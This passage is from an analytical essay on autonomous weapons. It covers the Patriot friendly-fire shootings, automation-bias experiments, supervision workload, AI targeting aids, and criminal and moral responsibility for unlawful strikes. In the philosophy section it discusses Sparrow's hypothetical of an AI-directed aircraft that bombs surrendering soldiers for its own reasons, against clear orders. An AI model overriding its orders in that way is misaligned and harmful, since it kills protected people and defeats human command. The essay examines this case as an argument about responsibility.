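The information was wrong for several reasons. Engineers had based the software's description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so the description was broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded one set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't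 see the wider air picture.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April, after interference between radars produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile that didn't exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

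Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version tells us more about the design because it explains how an officer could order a launch without intending to. The summary adds that two batteries and the command centre had all identified the jet as a missile, and this agreement made the operators "increasingly confident". Such agreement is weak evidence when everyone relies on similar radars and software.

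More time might have saved White. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed Army sources, the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The crew of a battery about 100 miles further south also saw a missile symbol, for the other F/A-18 in White's flight. They had longer to examine the data, and their officers held fire despite orders to launch.

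The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, poor information sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had misclassified just one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

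Crews were poorly prepared to question those alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft and missiles had deteriorated. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

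The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews need it, but doubts that people can supervise a nearly autonomous weapon reliably. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". CNAS says Patriot can revert quickly to human control, but a crew that has been watching a quiet screen all night still has to work out what is happening. This is also a problem for the 2026 US targeting doctrine, which relies on people to monitor actions that AI initiates.

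After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but crews would have had too little time to get permission to fire at many ballistic missiles. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later taught crews to question the system's output, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations the crews hadn't practised.

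### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon who makes the second mistake doesn't press the stop button because nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

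The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper gives the rates as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in one place and as 14 and 23 per cent in another, but the ratio is similar. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered to the cadets.

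Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help. The cadets' response to the testing information supports this. Their lower rate of switching is weaker evidence, because they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice.

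Holbrook and colleagues' robot experiments, which used a different task, produced a more worrying result. Participants reversed their judgement in well over half the cases in which the robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. An army therefore can't plan around a single rate of automation bias, because the rate depends on how hard the task is and what people believe about the adviser.

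*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the nine-country survey of 9,000 adults that included the civilian group, also found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-trust it than those who knew a lot. Older research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a weapon choose correctly 500 times may well be less ready to stop it the next time.

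People can also be too suspicious of the machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Training people simply to distrust the machine could therefore also cause accidents. It would be better for them to practise with a mixture of true and false alarms, some of them unannounced.

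None of these experiments reproduces a long night at a Patriot console. The participants knew that a decision was coming and paid attention for a few minutes. The results are therefore better evidence of how people judge advice than of whether a bored supervisor will notice that a decision is needed.

### One supervisor and many weapons

A supervisor of several weapons has less time and attention for each. Suppose each aircraft begins six attacks an hour at random times, and the supervisor needs 40 seconds to check each attack. If the aircraft fire unless he stops them, he never checks an attack that begins while he is checking another. If they need his approval to fire, that attack waits in a queue.

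| Aircraft per supervisor | Attacks he never checks, if they fire unless stopped | Average wait before he starts a check, if they need approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 48% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 15 | 50% | The queue keeps growing |

In the second arrangement, a supervisor with ten aircraft spends 40 minutes of every hour on checks, which leaves him 20 minutes spare. But a mobile target may leave before he finishes a check, so his commander will be tempted to shorten the checks or switch to the first arrangement. Real attacks also tend to come in bursts, which makes the figures in both columns worse.

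Hawley accepts that a heavy missile attack may require this loss of control, because people checking every interceptor would be overwhelmed. That is a good argument for automatic missile defence, where delay may kill the people under attack. The argument is much weaker for aircraft that hunt radars, since their commander can usually send fewer of them or assign more supervisors.

### Lost links and AI-suggested targets

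In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to fly small attack drones, so some drones carry software that can finish the attack without the pilot. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video, and the drone locks on to it and keeps following it if the link fails. The drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions because a person chose that particular vehicle. The ICRC likewise doesn't consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a chosen target. If the software instead searched for a new target after losing the link, the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

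Unlike the commander in the valley, the pilot of a locked-on drone knows what it is meant to hit. But once the link is lost, he can't call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle. So a weapon can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon and still give its operator less power to stop it than a supervised autonomous weapon would. Short flights reduce the danger because less can change in the last few seconds.

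Advisory systems leave the decision to people, at least formally. The American Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite reports that American forces used it extensively in the war against Iran, and that it got information to commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. Each person in such a team has to judge far more suggestions than before.

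The best-known dispute concerns Gaza, where Israel has used advisory systems called Gospel and Lavender. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must check independently that each target is lawful.

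Kahn and colleagues think the report that officers' checks took 20 seconds was probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they say that the way Lavender was used reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders chose to require. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records. If the checks did take 20 seconds, the officers' approval added very little. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes an American delegation's statement in Geneva that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". If Kahn and colleagues are right, investigators should look first at the commanders who set the confidence threshold.

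| System | Type | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Supervised autonomous weapon | Stop the launch, or abort the missile in flight, if there is time |
| Drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Call off the attack until the link fails |
| Drone that finds its own target after losing the link | Autonomous weapon | Nothing after the link fails |
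| Maven, Gospel and Lavender | Advisory systems | Reject the suggestion before anyone orders an attack |

### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who had little chance of stopping an attack may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, which protects the automated system's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over the system.

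The Patriot shootings fit this description only partly. The crews had limited control, but Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training, but it did not list misconduct by the crew.

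In the F/A-18 case, Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he hadn't aborted the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the officer had done what his training and superiors encouraged. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

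The Tornado's two dead crewmen are the clearest example of misplaced blame. Riggs reports that soldiers in another Patriot battery first heard that the crew were at fault, and that news stories said the two men had failed to switch on their identification equipment. The British inquiry concluded that the navigator had not turned it off, either by accident or on purpose. The airmen had less control over the Patriot than anyone else involved, and the public did not learn for more than a year that they had done nothing wrong.

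The Patriot record supports Elish's idea as a warning, but it doesn't show that operators always take the blame. It also shows that responsibility doesn't automatically pass to anyone else when operators are spared. Hawley traced the crews' mistakes to choices that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Central Command's announcements mention no penalty for any of those people either.

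The outcome was different in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025 and hasn't specified what other action it took. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some systemic. A captain has far more authority than a Patriot crew, so the Navy didn't simply blame someone powerless, but removing one officer doesn't fix systemic faults.

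Supervisors notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A supposed AI offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in their answers, which is a large effect. Yet people with one option didn't hold the AI's developer more responsible. They also made better decisions than the other groups, because the AI had removed the bad choices. Participants in every group rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

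These were ordinary volunteers, and their feelings don't determine what they deserved. But their position resembles that of an operator who can only accept a weapon's choice or press stop. An army that wants that operator to take the duty seriously has to provide a way to stop the weapon in time and a reason to believe that stopping it will help.

Investigators need to know whether the supervisor had a chance to intervene. They should be able to see what was on his screen, how old that information was, how many other weapons he was watching and how many seconds he had to act. This was nearly impossible after the F/A-18 shooting because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

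## Legal liability of authors, commanders and operators

An investigator with good records can identify who wrote the rule, who approved the mission and who could have stopped the weapon. A prosecutor then has to show that what one of those people did, and what that person knew or intended, fit an existing offence. The trial would usually take place in a national or military court. The International Criminal Court can also try war crimes, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it, and it acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to.

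### The offences and the routes to them

Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack kills or seriously injures someone. The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if it hurts no one. Both treaties also make it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, though the Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

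Liability depends largely on the meaning of "wilfully" and "intentionally". Article 30 of the *Rome Statute* requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports that many scholars think this excludes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilfully" to include recklessness. Even that reading excludes ordinary negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

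| Route | What the person must have done | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commission | Attacked civilians, alone, jointly with others or through another person | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute; wilfulness under the Protocol |
| Ordering | Told someone to commit a crime that the other person then committed or attempted | Meant the crime to happen, or knew that it would if the order was obeyed |
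| Aiding | Helped with the crime, for example by supplying the means | Under the Rome Statute, the purpose of making the crime easier; for the Yugoslavia tribunal, knowledge that the help assisted a crime |
| Command responsibility | Failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control | Knew, or should have known, about the crimes |
| Military discipline | Broke an order, a regulation or a duty | Varies by country and offence; carelessness can be enough |
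| State responsibility | Acted for a state in a way that broke its international obligations | None in general, though some obligations include one |

The last route leads to a claim against the state, not to a conviction.

### One strike in four versions

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft built to Arkin's design is searching for lorries that carry rocket launchers. At 02:15 on 3 August, it fires at a bus on a mountain road and kills 12 civilians, with no enemy soldiers or equipment nearby. In every version of the case, someone has skipped a feasible precaution, so the attack breaks the laws of war. But as Bo and colleagues point out, failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself. It can only help to prove that someone meant to hit civilians.

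**A badly written rule.** The staff officer's order was to attack "any long vehicle on the road after midnight". She believed that only launchers used the road at night and didn't check the bus timetable. If that is what happened, she was careless, and the army could discipline her. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew about the night bus and meant the order to cover it, perhaps from an email saying she wanted the service stopped. She would then have committed the crime through the operator who launched the aircraft, and could be guilty even if he was innocent. The commander's liability depends on whether he also knew about the bus when he approved her order.

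The order covered vehicles "longer than nine metres and carrying launch tubes", but the engineer typed "or" instead of "and" in the code, then signed for tests that he hadn't run. Twelve people died in the unlawful attack that followed. The false signature is a disciplinary matter and, in many armies, an offence. But the engineer probably isn't guilty of a war crime, because he didn't mean the aircraft to attack civilians and didn't know that it would. The commander and operator probably aren't guilty of one either, because they relied on his code, and Bo and colleagues think that users of a weapon may generally assume that the people before them acted in good faith. If nobody else committed a war crime, the engineer can't easily be guilty of aiding one.

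The order and the code were both correct, but a test report showed that the aircraft's software mistook one bus in five for a launcher at night. The commander read the report and approved the mission anyway. A prosecutor can prove that he knew about the danger, and the case depends on whether that knowledge is enough to convict him.

In this example of a firing override, the governor software blocked an attack because the target was carrying civilian passengers, according to its warning. The operator and his superior both acknowledged the warning and sent their codes to override the block. This is the prosecutor's best case, because two people chose a particular target after being warned that it was civilian. Both could be guilty of direct commission, but the prosecutor still has to prove that they believed the warning. If they had a report of a launcher disguised as a bus and honestly thought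 the software was wrong, they didn't intend to attack civilians, however poor their judgement was. The main evidence of what they believed would be the video, the radio recordings and the report itself.

In any of the first three versions, the operator might have seen the bus on his screen and done nothing. It's unclear whether that would be a crime. Bo and colleagues explain that the governments negotiating the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about failures to act. *Article 86* (1977) of the Protocol goes further and requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. Some national laws allow prosecution for such failures. A prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had a duty to stop the attack and time to do so, and that he let the missile hit the bus with the state of mind that the crime requires.

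### When a known risk becomes a crime

In the third version, the case could depend on the amount of traffic. If the aircraft examines each bus once and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it will mistake at least one bus for a launcher is 20 per cent with one bus on the road, 49 per cent with three (1 − 0.8³) and about 99 per cent with 20.

A commander who knew that 20 buses would pass was practically certain that the aircraft would attack one. Bo and colleagues regard practical certainty as enough under both the Protocol and the Rome Statute. A commander who expected one bus took a serious risk, but he probably didn't know that the aircraft would attack it "in the ordinary course of events". He might therefore be guilty under the broad reading of the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

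Many European legal systems have an intermediate category called *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts it. Lawyers disagree on whether the Rome Statute includes it. A commander who wrote "we may lose a bus, but we need those launchers" would fit the category much better than one who had convinced himself the road would be empty.

Ford, a US Army lawyer, argues for a lower standard in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, where gross negligence can be enough to convict a commander who acted in a way "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". This would cover a commander who approved the mission without opening the test report. But it's hard to reconcile with Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which mentions only intent and knowledge. A national court could still apply a lower standard if its own law contained one, and Bo and colleagues note that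 some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence.

For a charge under the Protocol, or for the Rome Statute's separate crime of wilful killing, the prosecutor must also prove that the commander caused the deaths. Causation is easy to prove when an aircraft searches one road for two hours. Ford imagines a weapon that someone activates in January to hunt enemy aircraft and that shoots down an airliner in April. If its owners had programmed it to attack the first airliner it met, whoever switched it on clearly caused the deaths. If the weapon picked the airliner from many objects, a court would need to know how well the weapon could tell civilian aircraft from military ones, whether the army had tested it in similar conditions, and whether the commander understood its limits.

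### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility may seem to solve the second version of the strike, because a superior can be guilty without intending the crime or even knowing about it. In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal required that the superior had command or control over subordinates who committed serious violations, knew or had reason to know about the violations, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

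Command responsibility relaxes the mental requirement for the superior, but the subordinate must still have committed a crime. A weapon can't commit one because it has no intent in the legal sense. Its commander can have it repaired or scrapped but can't punish it, and so can't meet the doctrine's duty to punish.

According to Bo and colleagues, one view is that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon is similar to a commander's relationship with a soldier. Exploring support for this view, Ford notes that a dictionary definition of "subordinate" includes things, and that the tribunal did not always require prosecutors to name individual subordinates if they could show which unit had committed the crime. But a unit is made up of people who can commit crimes, so the comparison doesn't help much. Ford accepts that a machine is not a subordinate within the meaning of the Geneva Conventions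 and their protocols.

The doctrine does apply to the superiors of the people who use the weapon. Suppose that in the fourth version a colonel commanded both the operator and the officer who approved the override. She didn't know about the August attack on the bus, but in July she had received two reports that the same pair had overridden the governor to hit civilian vehicles. If she left them in charge of the aircraft, she could be liable for failing to prevent the attack. The tribunal gave a similar example in Čelebići, of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. It held in another case that a commander is not liable merely because he knew of some risk, however low.

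The Protocol and the Rome Statute differ slightly on what the colonel had to know. Under the Protocol, the test is whether she had information that should have led her to conclude that her subordinates were committing a crime or about to commit one. Under the Rome Statute, the test is whether she should have known, so a colonel who never opened her reports would find it harder to defend herself. The Statute also requires that the crime resulted from her failure to exercise proper control.

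In the second version she isn't liable under this doctrine. She may have supervised the engineer very carelessly, but he committed no war crime for her to prevent. Bo and colleagues take a similar example from other scholars, in which a commander knows that a software update would make a weapon more accurate and doesn't install it. That is good evidence of negligence, but it leads to command responsibility only if someone under the commander then commits a crime with the weapon.

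A prosecutor doesn't need the doctrine of command responsibility to charge the officer who approved the override or the commander who launched the aircraft despite its fault, because both took part in the attack themselves. The prosecutor must prove the full mental element against each of them, and can't avoid this by calling the aircraft their subordinate.

### What a signature proves

In Arkin's design, the people who write the weapon's rules, authorise its missions and override its decisions would all have signed a document. A signature is most useful for proving what the signer knew. If a commander signed a page stating that the software mistook one bus in five for a launcher, he will struggle to convince a court that nobody told him. But the signature doesn't show how many buses he expected the weapon to hit, and under the Rome Statute that could decide the case.

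A signature can also prove that someone had a duty. The engineer's signature shows that testing the code was his job, and the computer's log shows that he didn't do it. This is probably enough for a disciplinary case, where the army has to prove only that he neglected his duty.

Bo and colleagues describe a similar use for weapons manuals. The army can put the limits from a weapon's legal review in its manual. Suppose the manual forbids using the weapon on roads with civilian traffic, and a commander has signed to confirm he has read it. If he sends the weapon there anyway, that is evidence of what he knew or intended. The evidence would be stronger if he also had to write down his reason for departing from the manual.

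Even if a commander signed a form saying "I accept full criminal responsibility for this mission", a court would still have to apply the definition of the crime, including any intent it requires. If he reasonably believed that the road was empty, signing the form wouldn't make him guilty of a war crime. An operator who clicked through 20 obligations at 03:40 may not have understood them, and his lawyer would certainly raise this.

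The record can also help the defence. It might show that the commander received a two-page summary that left out the fault, or that the operator asked about buses and an officer told him there were none. An army that keeps only the signatures would lose this evidence and might punish the wrong person.

### Civilian programmers and contractors

War-crimes law applies to civilians as well as soldiers, so a programmer at a private company could in principle be guilty of aiding an unlawful attack. In practice, three things make a conviction unlikely.

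A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but programmers often finish their work before the conflict starts. Ford cites the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international war-crimes case that held someone liable for acts committed before a conflict began. A programmer who sends the army a software update during the war has a weaker defence against liability.

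The work is also divided among many people. One team may label the training images, another may write the recognition software, and an officer may then change the settings in the field. A prosecutor would have to show whose contribution had a substantial effect on the crime.

State of mind is the hardest thing to prove. Under the Rome Statute, a helper must act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and a programmer who wants to sell a working product doesn't have that purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal's standard would require only knowledge that the work was assisting a crime. An engineer who learned that an army was deliberately using the weapon on buses and kept improving its ability to find them could meet that standard.

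The Rome Statute gives a manager at the company some protection that a military commander lacks. Commanders are liable if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes, but a civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. However, soldiers who obey the laws of war are immune from ordinary prosecution for their violent acts, and civilians generally are not. If the enemy captures a contractor who operated the weapon during a battle, it could try him for murder even if he attacked only lawful targets.

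### The responsibility of the state

The state could be responsible in all four versions. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. This includes the conduct of its armed forces and of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore can't escape responsibility for the firing override by showing that it had forbidden overrides. The commander's signature doesn't remove that responsibility either, because it only helps to prove that someone acting for the state approved the mission.

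Ford suggests that a court might treat the weapon as an entity that the state has empowered to act on its behalf. This seems unnecessary, since soldiers launched the aircraft and their conduct is already attributable to the state.

A private contractor's conduct in programming a weapon counts as the state's only if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. If a company sold the army a finished weapon with faulty software, a claimant might have to argue that the state broke its own duty, for instance by failing to review the weapon properly.

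This route doesn't require anyone to identify a guilty individual, so it suits the wrong translation much better than criminal law does. But it doesn't apply automatically. Bo and colleagues point out that states still disagree about when an unintended strike breaks the laws of war and when it's an accident. The bus case is fairly clear because someone skipped a feasible precaution. If the army had tested everything carefully and a sensor had failed for the first time that night, there might be no breach.

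A state might also plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. That defence fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, so it would not help a state whose army had read about the fault in its own test report.

Enforcement is the main weakness. The claim normally belongs to the state whose people were killed, and that state may have no court in which to bring it, so the victims' families may never receive compensation.

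### The captain of the *Fitzgerald*

Some armed forces hold commanders accountable without proving a crime, as the US Navy does with the captains of its ships. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), written by a Navy lawyer, uses the collision of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* to examine whether this practice would work for machines.

On 17 June 2017, the *Fitzgerald* was crossing shipping lanes near Japan at night. The captain had gone to bed and left two officers in charge of navigation. They had a duty to keep clear of three approaching ships, but they misidentified one, the *ACX Crystal*, and decided not to change course. They realised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven American sailors. Navy procedures required the officer in charge to call the captain, but the officer hadn't.

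The Navy removed the captain from command and brought court-martial charges against him. It later dismissed the charges for reasons unrelated to their merits, so the case doesn't show whether a court would have convicted him.

Pyle calls this practice "responsibility of command", to distinguish it from command responsibility in international law. The Navy can remove a captain for a subordinate's mistake without showing that the subordinate committed a war crime or that the captain should have known about one. An army with the same practice could remove the commander in any version of the bus strike, including the one in which an engineer typed the wrong word.

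Pyle then imagines that the captain had left an automated steering system in charge, with permission, and that the system had misidentified the *Crystal*. Pyle thinks the captain should be just as responsible as before. An officer can get tired, distracted or disobedient, while a machine follows its program, so a captain who answers for an officer should also answer for a more predictable machine.

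This argument is convincing about the decision to rely on the machine, but less so about the machine's mistakes. A captain can question a junior officer, watch how she handles a busy channel and refuse to leave her in charge. He may have no similar way to find out that the software confuses two kinds of ship, and a system that learned from examples can behave consistently and still surprise its users. The practice would be fairer if the Navy gave captains the test results and a real choice not to use the system.

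Removing a captain from command can end a career, but it isn't a criminal conviction and doesn't compensate anyone. It also holds the captain responsible for a mistake that an engineer in another organisation may have made.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ford thinks the present law is sufficient, although it may sometimes be difficult to apply. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise argue that states can adapt the existing rules and that a ban would be misguided. They point out that missiles and artillery also malfunction and people misuse them, yet nobody regards them as inherently illegal.

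The comparison with artillery is strong. If a shell falls short because of a manufacturing defect and kills a family, there may be no war criminal. Criminal law requires a guilty mind partly to protect soldiers who make honest mistakes in terrible conditions, and it would be unfair to drop that requirement because a weapon contains more software. The ICRC also stresses that a human always makes the decision to launch. A court can therefore always examine at least one person's judgement.

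In the thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, Akkus (2020) argues that weapons without meaningful human control can leave victims with nobody to hold accountable and therefore without a remedy. Akkus rejects proposals to apply command responsibility to the weapon or to split responsibility among several people, calling them impracticable, and would instead require human input for selecting a target and deciding to attack it.

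Bo and colleagues think both criminal law and state responsibility can apply, but want governments to specify what each person involved must know and do. Otherwise commanders can't tell in advance how much they have to find out about the weapon, and courts have no agreed standard for judging them afterwards.

The cases of the wrong translation and the known fault on a quiet road are the best evidence of a gap in criminal liability. In both, an army kills 12 civilians unlawfully, and a court applying the Rome Statute would probably acquit everyone. This can already happen with ordinary weapons, but an autonomous weapon divides the decision among more people, which makes it more likely that each was only slightly careless. The ICRC and others want new binding rules on the weapons, and governments could also change the rules on liability. Making it a crime to launch a weapon recklessly would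 cover the commander who read the test report but not the engineer who typed "or", and punishing such slips as war crimes would be too harsh. A rule that made the state pay compensation without proof of fault would be more useful to the passengers' families.

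## Whether accepting responsibility makes a person morally responsible

A court would probably acquit the engineer who typed "or" in the bus case, but most people would still blame him, because he signed for tests that he hadn't run. Moral blame requires some kind of fault, though not a defined offence, and sometimes nobody is at fault. Even if the designers warned the army about the weapon's limits, the engineer tested it properly and the commander read every report, the weapon may still kill people in a way that none of them expected. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is then responsible, and whether someone could become responsible by accepting responsibility beforehand.

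### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts with ordinary objects, such as a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, and this knowledge gives the user control over it. Matthias writes that when an operator uses a machine as its manual describes, she signals that she accepts responsibility for what it does.

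His argument then runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable actions.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manual tells her how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
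4. Neither of them can therefore justly bear responsibility for the harm that results.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn the traffic patterns by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but the lifts have to make mistakes while they learn. Nobody chose this mistake or could have prevented it.

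But someone chose to install lifts that experiment on their passengers. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a different question. He also thinks society can't realistically do without learning machines. That may be true of lifts and medical diagnosis, but people disagree about whether armies should use learning weapons at all.

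The two deaths at the clinic in the valley don't fit Matthias's argument, because the map was a list that anyone could have read and corrected. The responsibility gap he describes is harder to close, because nobody can read what a learning machine has learned the way they could read that list.

### Sparrow on the programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The aircraft had its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues that nobody could justly take the blame:

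1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the people it kills.
2. The programmers can't, if the weapon learns and makes choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander can't, if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because his orders influence its choice without determining it.
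4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least respect that an army owes its enemies. He argues that the relatives of enemies killed are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a kind of weapon that would typically have this result.

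The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Sparrow agrees that an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. He thinks the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar, but his argument is about later weapons, with internal states that work like beliefs and desires. A weapon run by a general-purpose AI model, which can make plans and give reasons for them, would be much closer to this description than a Harpy.

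He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear responsibility for them. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If a commander gave a ten-year-old a rifle, most people would blame him for the deaths that followed, even if he couldn't have predicted whom the child would shoot. He would be to blame because he armed someone who couldn't be trusted to decide.

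### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for these weapons, but think that the right design makes this possible. People explicitly accept responsibility at each step. The weapon's rules are written in symbols that people can read, and the team quotes Matthias's concession about such systems that "we can always check the stored information". Learning may not alter the rules during a mission. One component may revise them between missions, but the operator must see any changes before the next launch. In their view, the people who designed, deployed and commanded the weapon are therefore responsible for it.

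This is a good answer to the problem with the lifts for the rules themselves, but Arkin and colleagues exclude neural networks and similar methods only from the ethical components. The software that recognises targets may still use them. An operator can read the order "attack any transmitting air-defence radar", but what the network treats as a radar depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. If the network mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry, the weapon won't apply the rule that protects ambulances.

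Preventing the network from learning during the mission helps. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University and Oxford, thinks a weapon's unpredictability may then be low enough for some uses, provided that it also has a short range and little firepower and that no civilians are nearby. Engineers can test the exact version that the army will use, but not on everything it will meet. If they test it on 300 different civilian lorries, a network that mistakes one in 100 for a target would still identify all of them correctly about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). On a road with 500 civilian lorries, it would make about five mistakes. Even this calculation assumes that the lorries on the road look like those in the test, which they may not in snow or after the enemy has painted them.

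A commander who knows an autonomous weapon's error rate knows what risk he is taking. Matthias would say that such figures don't help, because they can't guarantee that the machine won't make an error. This standard is too strict, because we hold an artillery officer responsible for firing near a village even though the officer knows only roughly how far shells scatter.

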